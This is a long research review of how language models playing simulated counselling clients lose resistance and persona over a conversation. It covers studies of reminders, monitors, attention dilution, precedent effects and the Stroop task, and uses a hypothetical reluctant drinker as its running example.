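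The four large models resisted about as often (36% to 38%) as a model that Liu and colleagues had specially trained to resist (38%), but they were worse at choosing when to do it. The reference client had also resisted at 59% of the moments when GPT-5.1 did, and GPT-5.1 resisted at 63% of the moments when the reference client did. These two figures give GPT-5.1 a combined score of 61 out of 100. The other three large models scored 49 to 55, and the trained model scored 74.

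So these models do follow an instruction to resist, at least when the prompt explains what resistance looks like. Their poor timing may be partly an artefact of the reference conversations, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the resistance into them and the trained model learned from the same dataset. A client who resists at a different moment isn't necessarily unrealistic. When counsellors rated how well the resistance suited its context, the gap was smaller, though neither model did well. GPT-5.1 scored 1.35 out of 3 and the trained model scored 1.58.

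When prompted in the same way, the small model Qwen3-8B resisted more often (45%) than any of the large models, but it missed about half of the moments in the reference. Liu and colleagues describe it as strongly biased towards cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the 45%.

Because the counsellor's lines were fixed, the experiment could not show whether a live counsellor would gradually overcome the client's resistance. In a second experiment, which used full sessions, Liu and colleagues found that Patient-Ψ clients, which had a profile but no explicit instructions to be difficult, cooperated in 88% of their reactions. Clients run by Yang and colleagues' tracking method and set to low receptivity cooperated in 62%.

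How much a simulated client resists also depends on the counsellor. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 models as counsellors with simulated clients designed to resist. The clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns when the counsellor was a general-purpose model, but argued and denied significantly more with models specialised for counselling. The general-purpose models mostly offered psychological information and asked questions, and avoided engaging with the resistance. A client who isn't challenged has little to resist, so a high cooperation rate doesn't always mean that the simulated client failed to follow its instructions.

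These 2026 experiments all measure whether a client pushes back, which someone who fully understands his problem can also do, so none of them tests unawareness. GPT-5.1 is also older than GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that played Mohammadi and colleagues' patients, and few of those patients were prompted to lack insight. It is still unknown whether a current model can stay unaware when given a detailed prompt to do so.

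### How much is wrong from the first reply

One of Yang and colleagues' clients is Nick, a teenager who has tried drinking once or twice. In the original video, he doubts that information about alcohol is meant for him. He says he hadn't thought about how drinking would affect his sport only after the counsellor lists that among several risks.

GPT-3.5-turbo played Nick from his profile. After a scripted greeting, the counsellor asks what brings him in, and Nick says he is concerned about alcohol and its effects. In his next reply, he says he has been thinking about the risks to his goals. In the one after that, he explains that drinking could harm his performance and cost him his chance of a soccer scholarship, although the counsellor has not mentioned sport. This Nick was too open from his first unscripted reply, so he had hardly any resistance to lose later.

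Nick is only one example, but the receptivity scores show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4 to base the scores especially on how the client behaved before he acknowledged a problem, so the averages of 3.86 to 4.42 for prompt-only clients mostly reflect the early part of the session. The timing of motivation also fits, though "turn" is ambiguous in their paper. If it means a single message, the client with the plainest prompt became motivated at about his third reply, and his first reply was scripted.

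Clients whose prompts describe more fully how to behave can start convincingly, and more of their failures seem to come later, through drift. Bodonhelyi and colleagues' early patients began in character but lost their style after four to six messages from the user, much as Chen and colleagues' resistant patient did after the first few exchanges. When the prompt gives only a profile or a label such as "low", most of the failure is probably there from the start.

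None of these researchers scored openness reply by reply, so the split is a rough judgement. There is even less evidence for awareness. Kim and colleagues' 4.15 could come from clients who explained themselves immediately or from clients who took ten replies to do so.

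## Measurements of drift turn by turn, and trials of reminders

To tell whether a character drifted or was played badly from the start, researchers have to score it several times within one conversation. The groups that have done so mostly studied characters who have a psychiatric condition and talk about it willingly. They have variously reported steep drift, almost no drift, and slight drift towards exaggeration. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured drift.

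### A student whose symptoms fade

The best evidence that a persona can fade comes from a trial of reminders. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. The student was played by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B. DeepSeek also played the friend, asking short, interested questions about lectures, group work and homework. The persona prompt describes someone who "often" or "sometimes", depending on the version, loses focus, leaves work unfinished, misplaces things and interrupts people. It also instructs the model to converse openly and be honest about these experiences.

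Each conversation lasted 28 turns, or 14 exchanges. After every four turns, all four models acted as judges. They read only those four turns, without the persona prompt, and rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. Each conversation therefore had seven scores, each covering two of the student's replies.

Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The students showed plenty of symptoms in their first two replies and few in their last two, although the persona prompt was in the input throughout. A student might begin by saying she had watched a fly for the whole lecture and then lost her notes, and end by discussing the group project as calmly as her friend. (The example is invented.)

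The judges agreed closely, at 0.97 for their combined score, where 1 is perfect. But they were the same four models that played the students, and no clinician checked their ratings of these conversations.

### Five ways of reminding the model

Leins and colleagues tested three kinds of message. A generic reminder was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona and continue in a way that reflected it. A full reminder repeated the whole persona prompt. A specific instruction came from a separate monitor model, which compared the student's latest symptom ratings with those from the first four turns and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. For example, if the student no longer showed restlessness, the monitor could write an instruction to show some.

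The software showed each message only to the model, not the friend, and removed it after one reply. On the fixed schedule, it sent a message after the second, fourth and sixth scores. On the triggered schedule, it sent one whenever the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. It sent generic and full reminders on both schedules, but specific instructions only on the triggered one.

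| Message | Schedule | First score | Last score | Later fall per four turns | Cut in that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Generic reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Generic reminder | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full reminder | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full reminder | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

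All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The 87% figure covers only the decline from the second score onwards, because no message could take effect earlier. By then the students had lost about 6 points. Over the whole conversation, students with specific instructions lost 7.7 points, 61% less than students with no intervention.

The monitor mostly held the student's score near the level it had already fallen to. Because the monitor took its targets from the first four turns, it could in principle have returned the score to its starting level.

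Sending reminders only when the score moved gave no overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. One reason may be that the trigger was very sensitive. With the trigger, the median conversation had five reminders when they were generic and four when they were full, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A trigger also acts only after the character has slipped. Leins and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this trigger, and a more selective one might do better.

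Repeating the whole persona worked slightly better than the generic reminder, but the difference was statistically clear only when Leins and colleagues pooled the two versions of the student. Generic reminders had no statistically clear effect on students with moderate symptoms. The researchers suggest that a generic reminder may be enough to restore an obvious character but too vague for a subtle one, though they did not test this directly. If so, a generic reminder would probably do little for Martin, because failing to see a problem is subtler to act than being distracted.

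### Rebound and relapse

On the fixed schedule, a reminder came before every second score, so the scores in between show whether its effect lasted. When a reminder came between two scores, the average barely moved, falling by 0.55 points with generic reminders and rising by 0.82 with full ones. When there was no reminder, it fell by 4.77 and 5.19 points respectively. These larger falls include the steep drop before the first reminder, so they probably exaggerate the relapse, but the scores clearly zigzagged.

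The true rebound may be larger than these averages suggest, because each score covers two replies and the message was in the input for only the first. That first reply stayed in the transcript, where the model could have copied its manner. Apparently a fresh example of the student's symptoms was not enough to keep the model in character without the message.

The zigzag also inflates the last scores in the table. The software sent its final scheduled reminder just before the last four turns, so the last score includes a reply given right after a reminder. A person talking to the student between reminders would have found the student less in character.

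In separate runs, Leins and colleagues sent five reminders instead of three. The last score rose only from 10.9 to 12.2 with generic reminders and from 13.2 to 13.6 with full ones. The sixth score, which fell in a gap in the original schedule, rose more, by 3.4 points with generic reminders and 4.6 with full ones. The five reminders still reached only 5 of the student's 14 replies. Leins and colleagues did not try a reminder with every message, as Chen and colleagues did in 2023.

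### A monitor that could teach to the test

The specific instructions did far better than the other messages, but the reason is unclear. The monitor received a list of 18 symptoms with a target and a current rating for each, and the judges then scored the student on the same symptoms. If the rating for restlessness is below its target, the monitor can tell the student to fidget, and the judges will find fidgeting. That would raise the score even if the student had become less natural to talk to. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they did not measure naturalness.

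The specific instructions also combined material from the recent conversation, the symptom ratings and an extra model's advice, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. The target was the student's behavior in the first four turns, so if a model had opened with a caricature of ADHD, the monitor would have prompted it to continue the caricature.

The approach is still promising, and it resembles the checker that Jang and colleagues used to correct simulated difficult hospital patients. A designer could build a similar monitor for Martin, but it would need to correct him without giving him the insight he is supposed to lack. An instruction such as "you have started to connect your drinking with your father's death, so stop" states the connection in the model's input more plainly than before. Repeating a persona prompt that lists his core beliefs carries the same risk. This problem did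 not arise with the ADHD student, because she is supposed to know and talk about her symptoms.

### Fading in conversation but not on a questionnaire

The same group had already shown that the answer depends on whether researchers observe the character or question it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with ADHD in 18-turn conversations. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire in character, and three model judges filled in the observer version. Both forms give a score from 0 to 36.

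Between the first and last checks, the questionnaire scores of characters with strong symptoms rose by 0.2 points, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5. With moderate symptoms, the scores did not change and the ratings fell by 2.4. The fall in ratings varied a lot between models. With strong symptoms, it was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges rated the whole conversation up to each check, including the early replies, which probably made the decline look smaller than it was.

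In a larger follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 3,952 nine-exchange conversations with five models, mostly about a day at school or at work. The judges rated each stretch of conversation separately. When a student with strong symptoms chatted freely with a friend about school, the judges' ratings fell by 4.0 points, while the score from the student's own answers rose by 0.1.

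The researchers gave the questionnaire to a copy of the conversation and then discarded the copy, so the answers could not reinforce the character in the original conversation. When an item named a symptom, the model only had to match it to the persona prompt in its input. In an ordinary chat, the friend may not ask about symptoms, and the model has to bring them in unprompted.

To test how much the questions mattered, the researchers replaced the friend with nine fixed questions. These covered three situations, such as a teacher talking to the class for 20 to 30 minutes, and included neutral follow-ups such as "What do you mean by that?" The judges' ratings fell by 0.1 points with the fixed questions, compared with 4.0 with the friend. Conversations about work showed the same contrast.

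So the models could still play the persona late in the conversation when someone raised a suitable subject. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues therefore caution that ratings may fall because the models have fewer chances to show symptoms, rather than because they have lost the persona. They add that fixed questions can make a conversation less natural and mechanically draw out the behavior researchers want to measure.

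A lack of suitable topics is a less convincing explanation for the steeper fall that Leins and colleagues found, because the friend in their study had instructions to keep to lectures, group work and homework. The friend could still ask what the group project was about without giving the student much reason to sound distracted, but a student who often loses focus might be expected to wander off the subject anyway.

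The judges seem reasonably reliable for this kind of task. Five psychologists rated 20 of the models' written accounts of a working day, and their average ratings agreed closely with the judges' (0.95). However, these accounts were single pieces of writing, not stretches of conversation.

A questionnaire can also fail to show that a persona is missing. Models told only "You are a student" scored themselves at 18.2 on average, almost the same as the 18.0 for the moderate ADHD personas. The judges easily told the two apart from their accounts of a school day, rating the plain students at 4.4 and those with moderate ADHD at 16.6.

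Asking Martin is therefore an unreliable way for a school to check whether he has stayed in character. If the student counsellor ends the session by asking whether he has a drinking problem, Martin may well deny it, as his prompt requires, even though he explained minutes earlier that he drinks to avoid grieving.

A questionnaire could also help check whether Martin is unaware, because an unaware client should rate himself as fine while observers see a problem. In the larger ADHD study, students with strong symptoms rated themselves as worse (30.2) than did the judges who read their accounts (21.1). Their prompts did not ask for unawareness, so this is not a failure, but a researcher could look for the opposite gap in a client meant to have little insight.

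### Patients who stay ill, and too ill

Language models playing patients with eating disorders hardly drifted in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026). The study used five published cases, all women, each with the patient's actual score on a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 6. The prompts left out these scores, and the models answered the questionnaire in character after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges.

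From the third exchange to the ninth, the average score rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points for four of the five models. It fell by 0.09 for the fifth, which could easily be chance. Most of the rise came from items about restricting food. The prompt contained no instruction for the patient to get worse, so the rise counts as drift, but it is very small.

The scores were steady but often far too high. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models playing her from the full case description scored 4.08 to 5.37. They came within about 0.4 points of the most severe patient's score of 5.25. The models gave nearly every patient close to the maximum for worry about body shape and weight, however serious her case was. Haase and colleagues call the result a "missing middle", because the models could portray severe illness but not moderate illness.

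A longer prompt did not fix this. The researchers compared prompts containing the full case description, only the symptoms that keep the disorder going, or the diagnosis with a few basic facts and figures. The choice of prompt explained just 1% of the variation in scores. The models could score low, since they scored close to zero when the prompt described a healthy woman.

The method probably explains some of the steadiness. The nine fixed questions concerned food or the patient's feelings about it, and one described a Friday night with pizzas and leftover cake in the fridge. Fixed questions had also nearly eliminated fading in the ADHD students. The main measure was a questionnaire completed by the patient, which names each symptom again. When model judges rated the conversations in stages, their ratings of patients played by GPT-5.4 fell while those patients' own scores rose. But the judges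 often disagreed with one another, so their ratings are weaker evidence than the observer ratings of the students.

A character can therefore fade in spontaneous talk and still look stable, or even exaggerated, on a questionnaire. The items prompt the model to mention each symptom, and where the persona prompt doesn't specify severity, the model seems to fall back on a stereotype of the illness.

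Haase and colleagues did not test other conditions, but a similar stereotype would spoil the portrayal of Martin. He has four or five beers a night and argues with his wife, and the model could turn him into a textbook alcoholic. If he stayed that way for the whole session, a drift measurement would give him a perfect score. A high score for worry also requires a patient to know that she is worried and admit it, but Martin should lack that kind of self-knowledge.

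### Does drift level off?

The students who received no reminders were still fading at turn 28. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift usually stops growing and settles at a level that reminders can lower. They tested small and medium-sized open models on two tasks. In one, the model kept rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, the model played shoppers and air travellers with goals such as exchanging a keyboard.

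Their measure compares the tested model with GPT-4.1, which receives the same goal and the same conversation. Each model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If q is the tested model's probability for a token y, and p is GPT-4.1's, the divergence D at a given turn is:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over all the possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they disagree.

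Dongre and colleagues then looked at how D changes from one turn to the next. They fitted a straight line to the change:

D(next) − D(now) = a + b × D(now)

If b is negative, a high divergence D tends to fall. The change is zero when D equals −a/b, which they treat as the equilibrium. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was 20.4.

They describe a negative b as a restoring force, but this goes further than the numbers allow. Rearranging the equation gives:

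D(next) = a + (1 + b) × D(now)

When b is −1, the last term disappears and the current divergence has no influence on the next one, so the values scatter around an average. An unusually high value will still tend to come before a lower one, because it was unusually high. Five of the six published estimates of b lie between −0.96 and −1.43, fairly close to what random scatter would produce. These estimates are good evidence that divergence did not climb steadily over these short tasks, but weak evidence that anything was correcting it.

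The sixth estimate, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, has a different problem. The value of b was −2.44, so 1 + b is −1.44. On the fitted line, the model would not settle at the supposed equilibrium of 17.6, because any departure from it would switch direction and grow by 44% each turn.

The reminders had mixed effects. They lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. With the shoppers and travellers, two reminders cut the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The gain was clearer in another model's ratings of how well the character kept to its profile and goal, which rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

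Leins and colleagues do not think the steady decline they found contradicts this. They compared each student's replies with that student's first ones, whereas Dongre and colleagues compared a model with GPT-4.1. They also suggest that a shopping assistant's questions may keep bringing the goal back into the conversation. By contrast, a friend who asks about school does not remind the student that she has ADHD.

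Comparing models in this way could miss drift in a reluctant client such as Martin. GPT-4.1 reads the same transcript, so it might also let him open up too soon. If both models drifted in the same way, the divergence would be close to zero. Drift that levelled off would not be very reassuring either if Martin understood himself perfectly by then.

### A client who becomes the adviser

Some drift may come from the software around the model. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied conversations in which one model plays a client and another responds. They looked especially at "echoing", where one speaker takes over the other's role. In their example, a client says she feels overwhelmed by financial planning, but in her second reply she asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By turn 13 she is offering emotional support.

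Chat software normally labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. When two models talk to each other, sharing the same labeled transcript can mislead one of them about which messages are its own. Luo and Laban address this by storing who said what and relabeling the transcript before every reply, without changing the words of the messages. The client model then sees its own messages as "self" and the responder's as "partner", and the responder sees the reverse.

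Human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the models used, and in none with the relabelled transcript. Echoing was most common when GPT-4o-mini played both parts. The persona prompt was the same in both versions, so a model playing a client does not always need a better persona prompt when it starts to sound like a counsellor.

This may matter less when a human counsellor talks to one simulated client, because the software can treat the client's replies as the model's own. It could matter a great deal when a model plays both sides, as in the sessions that Kim and colleagues' experts reviewed. Nothing suggests that those sessions had this particular fault, but researchers who test simulated clients against AI therapists should check for it.

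Luo and Laban also measured drift in the persona itself. Before the conversation and at intervals during it, they asked the client three questions, about the principles behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one

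A score of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 2 is the maximum. When GPT-4o-mini played both client and responder, drift grew over the conversation, and relabelling slowed that growth. Across three pairs of models, relabelling cut average drift by 0.006 to 0.042. The reduction was statistically clear in every case except DeepSeek's answers about motivation.

But an answer can change even when the model has kept the persona. Suppose Martin first says that nothing much motivates him, and later says that he wants his wife to stop nagging. The drift score would rise, even though both answers suit him. These questions also share the weakness of the ADHD questionnaire, because they show how the character describes himself when asked rather than how he behaves.

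### Resistance and disclosure by turn

None of these characters centres on resistance or denial. The ADHD students had instructions to be open and honest, so their fading symptoms don't show that they became too open. The same measurement could be misleading for a guarded client. If judges scored Martin on signs of problem drinking, a falling score might mean that he had stopped revealing the problem, as his prompt asks.

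The ADHD results suggest that behaviour a prompt adds to a model's usual manner can wear off within a dozen exchanges, and Martin's guardedness is that kind of behaviour. But a counsellor, unlike a friend, keeps asking about his drinking, which may remind the model that he is supposed to deny having a problem, much as the fixed questions kept bringing out the students' symptoms. Her questions also invite him to explain himself, and the existing measurements can't show which effect would be stronger.

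The introduction to *When Clients Stop Following* states that many simulated clients become compliant after only a few turns, but gives no figures for each turn. This general observation fits what Chen and colleagues noticed in 2023.

*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) comes closer to measuring resistance itself. Its client has a hidden level of trouble in the relationship with the counsellor, and each level has its own instruction. When nothing is wrong, the client should show only its ordinary resistance. After a minor hurt, it should still answer, but less fully and less willingly. At the most serious level, it should turn against the counselling and show this strongly. A check at each turn tests whether the client's behaviour matches the current level.

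That is a sensible way to test resistance, but if the model receives an instruction for the client's current level, a good match shows that it can follow that instruction, not how long a single prompt at the start would keep a client guarded. Another check marks the client as less natural for repeated very short replies, which could penalise a convincing Martin for answering "a few", "not really" and "I suppose".

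None of these studies plots disclosure or resistance by turn for a client with one guarded prompt, though others may. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations with personas whose self-disclosure was low, medium or high, but they did not measure whether the low-disclosure clients stayed that way. A researcher could check by scoring how much each of those clients' replies reveals and plotting the scores by turn. The conversations would be less useful for studying insight, because none of the persona settings covers it.

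## Evidence on attention: the instructions against the growing transcript

The usual explanation for drift is that the persona prompt stays the same length while the transcript grows. Chen and colleagues acted on a version of this idea in 2023, when they put their hidden reminder at the end of the input. A language model gives numerical weights to the text in its input, so researchers can test the explanation by measuring how much of the weight falls on the prompt.

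### How the prompt's share shrinks

Today's chat models are mostly transformers, a design whose layers each contain several attention heads. Before the model produces a token, each head scores every token in the input, converts the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the information stored at those positions. If s(j) is the score of token j, then:

weight of token j = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(i))

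The weights are all positive, and they add up to 1 because the sum runs over every token i in the input. The prompt's share is the total weight on its tokens.

Suppose Martin's persona prompt has 200 tokens, each exchange adds 100, and an attention head gives every token the same score. After n exchanges, the prompt's share of the attention is 200 / (200 + 100n). That is 67% after one exchange, 50% after two, 20% after eight and 10% after eighteen. The share is proportional to 1/t, where t is the input length. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives the same law for uniform attention.

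Real attention heads don't weight tokens equally, although *Rhea* (2025), which proposes storing instructions apart from the conversation history, states that they do. Scores depend on what the tokens are, and they differ from head to head. If a head scored every prompt token 2 points above every transcript token, each prompt token would get about 7.4 times the weight of a transcript token, and the prompt would still get 45% of the head's attention after eighteen exchanges. That share would keep falling unless the prompt's scoring advantage rose in line with the logarithm of the transcript's length.

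### Eight exchanges of self-chat

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied both drift and attention in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful, and had the copies talk to each other for eight exchanges. The set of 100 instructions also covered characters, answer formats and facts to remember.

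To test a chatbot at a given point, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a probe question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and generated a new answer. The probe never entered the real conversation. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

In tests of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less as the conversations went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. LLaMA also gradually began to follow the instruction given only to its partner. The chatbot still drifted when its partner had no instruction, so the drift did not depend on a competing instruction.

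Li and colleagues then tracked the prompt's share of attention in twelve conversations. The share dropped sharply from one reply to the next but stayed nearly level while the chatbot was writing a reply. If the model weighted all tokens equally, the share would fall smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. The partner's words seemed to reduce the share much more than the chatbot's own did.

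Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they assume that the prompt's arrows lie close together in a narrow cone. Attention averages arrows using positive weights, and an average of arrows inside a cone stays inside it. The chatbot's tokens therefore stay inside the cone, while the partner's can point anywhere and widen it. As the cone widens, the prompt's original cone takes up less of the space the conversation occupies.

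The proof leaves out parts of the model and assumes that the remaining processing keeps arrows in the cone, which is a large part of what it is meant to explain. In the proof's most extreme case, the partner's tokens point in random directions until the cone fills the whole space. That can't happen in a conversation with LLaMA2 70B, because its input holds at most 4,096 tokens, fewer than the 8,192 dimensions of its space. The theory also describes how much the chatbot's output could vary, but doesn't predict that the chatbot would become more cooperative.

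The attention measurements are also limited. Li and colleagues show the pattern in one of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B, but they measured drift in the much larger 70B version. They acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also found that training with human feedback increased the prompt's share of attention but did not stop its decline.

### Forcing more attention onto the prompt

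If falling attention causes drift, raising it should help. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, changes the weights in every head as the model runs. It replaces the prompt's share π with a larger one:

new share = π^k, where k is between 0 and 1

With k at 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. The method then scales down the weights on the transcript so that the total is still 1.

Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it further. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the prompt before the partner's messages. However, repetition worked better late in the conversation, when a designer worried about drift would most need the help. This trial used only five instructions.

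Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, went further with instruction-guided attention. Their method calculates attention over the instruction and the rest of the input separately, then mixes the results:

output = 0.6 × (instruction) + 0.4 × (everything else)

The instruction gets 60% of the attention weight whether the conversation has ten exchanges or fifty. If compliance falls in longer conversations because the instruction's share of attention shrinks, then keeping that share fixed should stop the decline.

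Instruction-guided attention made Gemma 2 27B follow rules more often in long conversations. The researchers built conversations in which the model had kept to a rule, such as answering in bullet points, until one planted reply broke it. The final question came five exchanges later. In conversations of 10, 25 and 50 exchanges, the unmodified model obeyed the rule 74%, 34% and 32% of the time, compared with 84%, 85% and 81% with instruction-guided attention. The improvement of "up to 79%" in the paper's abstract is the relative rise in the average, from 46% to 83%.

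On the smaller Gemma 7B, the method lowered average compliance from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often gave evasive answers. When the researchers raised the instruction's weight to 80%, the model produced gibberish. On the larger model, restating the rule after each violation worked almost as well as the method, with average compliance of 78%, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

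These trials show that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it. They are weaker evidence that *fading* attention caused the drift, since extra attention might help even if the drift had another cause. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports a causal experiment that supports attention decay. But it also reports that, in conversations, a boost that grew with the logarithm of the input's length worked no better than a constant boost of the same average size.

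The boost also made the model echo its instruction, which would be a serious problem for an unaware character. Split-softmax multiplies every prompt token's attention weight by the same factor, so strengthening "he sees no problem" also strengthens any mention of Martin's grief in the prompt.

### The transcript as precedent

The transcript also contains examples of how the character talks. The model continues that text, so each cooperative reply may make another more likely, even if the prompt keeps its full share of attention.

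Suppose, using invented figures, that Martin has a 10% chance of giving an open reply after a guarded one and an 80% chance after an open one. If he starts out guarded, his first reply is open 10% of the time, his second 17% and his fifth 28%, and the figure levels off at 33%. He drifts toward openness even though the prompt's influence hasn't changed.

Robinette and colleagues tested precedent directly by editing the model's earlier replies. They made every earlier reply obey the rule in one version, made every reply break it in another, and left the replies unchanged in a third. They also varied how often the user stated the rule. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B obeyed style rules after 50 exchanges.

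| Earlier replies | Rule never stated | Stated once, at the start | Stated in every user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All broke the rule | 2% | 22% | 30% |
| Left alone | 3% | 28% | 34% |
| All obeyed the rule | 58% | 88% | 92% |

The model did better with 49 good examples and no rule (58%) than with a rule in every message and 49 bad examples (30%). The two smallest models showed the same pattern. Gemma 2 27B was the exception, obeying 25% of the time with good examples and no rule, and 44% with a rule in every message and bad examples.

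Good examples also protected Llama 3 70B from the effects of length. When the user stated the rule once and every reply obeyed it, compliance was 91% after 10 exchanges and 88% after 50. When every reply broke the rule, compliance fell from 62% to 22%. So for Llama, most of the harm from a long conversation came from the bad replies. Gemma 2 27B again differed. Its compliance fell from 81% to 59% even with perfect examples, so length alone can also reduce compliance.

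A single slip can make some models much less likely to follow a rule later. In the 25-exchange conversations, Gemma 2 27B followed style rules 66% of the time when all its earlier replies had done so, but only 9% of the time in the test with a planted slip. The other models' rates fell by 2 to 14 percentage points. In the planted-slip test, the model wrote its own replies after the slip, as it would in a real session, so further violations may have contributed to the drop.

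When another model rewrote the offending reply in the transcript, Gemma 2 27B's average compliance rose only from 46% to 52%, far less than restating the rule raised it. Llama 3 70B's compliance hardly changed. A single good reply probably has little influence when many others contradict it, as the ADHD students' relapses between reminders also suggest.

All of these tests use rules that a program can check, in conversations that are mostly unrelated trivia questions. Guardedness is harder to copy than bullet points, and a denial can take many forms. Still, the results suggest that a designer should make sure Martin's first few replies are good, perhaps by writing them herself, and should discard a bad reply before it enters the transcript. Jang and colleagues' checker already discards replies in which a simulated hospital patient breaks character badly.

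### The partner's side of the transcript

Half of the earlier messages that the model treats as precedent come from the other speaker. Li and colleagues' chatbots adopted their partners' instructions just from reading the messages their partners wrote while following them. A counsellor who asks warm, reflective questions supplies many examples of thoughtful talk about feelings, and Martin's replies may come to match that style.

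The same thing may have happened to the ADHD students. Leins and colleagues told the model playing the friend to be an empathetic listener who appreciates the student's openness, but they didn't vary the friend's manner or measure attention.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues replaced the friend with fixed questions that also prompted symptoms, so the friend's warmth wasn't the only thing that changed. *When Clients Stop Following* has a similar limitation, because the 19 counsellor models it compares differed in technique as well as tone. A cleaner experiment would give Martin the same questions in a warm version and a curt one.

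### Length or conflict

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan argued in 2026 that transformers lack executive control, which in people includes holding on to a goal while suppressing an automatic response. They used the Stroop task, in which a person sees colour words and names the colour of the ink. The word "red" in blue ink slows people down because they read it automatically, but they can stay accurate through a long list.

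*AI fails classic attention test*, published in PNAS Nexus, found that language models became less accurate at naming the ink color of mismatched words, such as "red" printed in blue, as the lists grew longer. GPT-4o was correct for 91% of mismatched words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, though all of these models are now old.

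The control conditions are the most useful part for understanding drift because they show that the models could manage a long list by itself. *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, from Neuroscience News, reprints the abstract, which reports that accuracy stayed excellent when word and ink matched and that the models read words almost perfectly. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that they also had little trouble naming the colour of strings of X's. When a long list also required the models to resist the habit of reading the words, they failed and went back to reading.

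Patel attributes this to attention, which can impose only a "soft constraint" on the habit. This fits the formula for attention weights, in which exp(s) is never zero, so a head can reduce a token's influence but not remove it. Martin's prompt similarly requires a chat model to resist its trained habit of explaining, since Martin must keep denying a problem while the transcript fills with evidence of it.

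The analogy is limited because the Stroop lists were single images, with no second speaker and no character to play. Patel told Dolan that few tasks set such a strong habit against the instruction, and that more training would probably let models handle longer lists. Models that wrote code to identify the colours tended to solve the task perfectly. He regards that as avoiding the test, but a designer who wanted a convincing Martin would welcome such a workaround.

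Other work also suggests that length is only part of the cause. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift away from the ordinary assistant persona in long coding sessions across 23 models. Compacting the transcript, which shortens it, did not reliably undo the drift, but restating the instruction did. If dilution were the only cause, a shorter transcript should have helped. However, compaction may preserve the transcript's tone, in which case the bad precedent would remain.

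The subject of the conversation also affects how far a model drifts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during four kinds of conversation. The models stayed close to their assistant persona throughout coding and writing help, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Simple dilution does not explain that difference.

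### The first reply and the direction of drift

Attention decay correctly predicts that a character weakens as the transcript grows and partly recovers after a reminder, but it can't explain a client who is too open from the start. When Martin answers a first question of 50 tokens, his 200-token prompt makes up 80% of the input, and there are no earlier replies to copy. Yet Yang and colleagues' simulated teenager, Nick, already discussed his concerns about alcohol in his first unscripted reply. Many failures in the prompt experiments were of this kind, and extra attention to a prompt containing only "Receptivity: 3" would probably not fix them.

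A weaker prompt also doesn't explain why a client becomes *more* cooperative. If Martin lost hold of his instructions, he could just as easily turn hostile or change the subject. Something else in the input or the model must push him towards cooperation. Precedent can amplify a slip towards openness once it has happened, but it would amplify a slip towards rudeness just as much.

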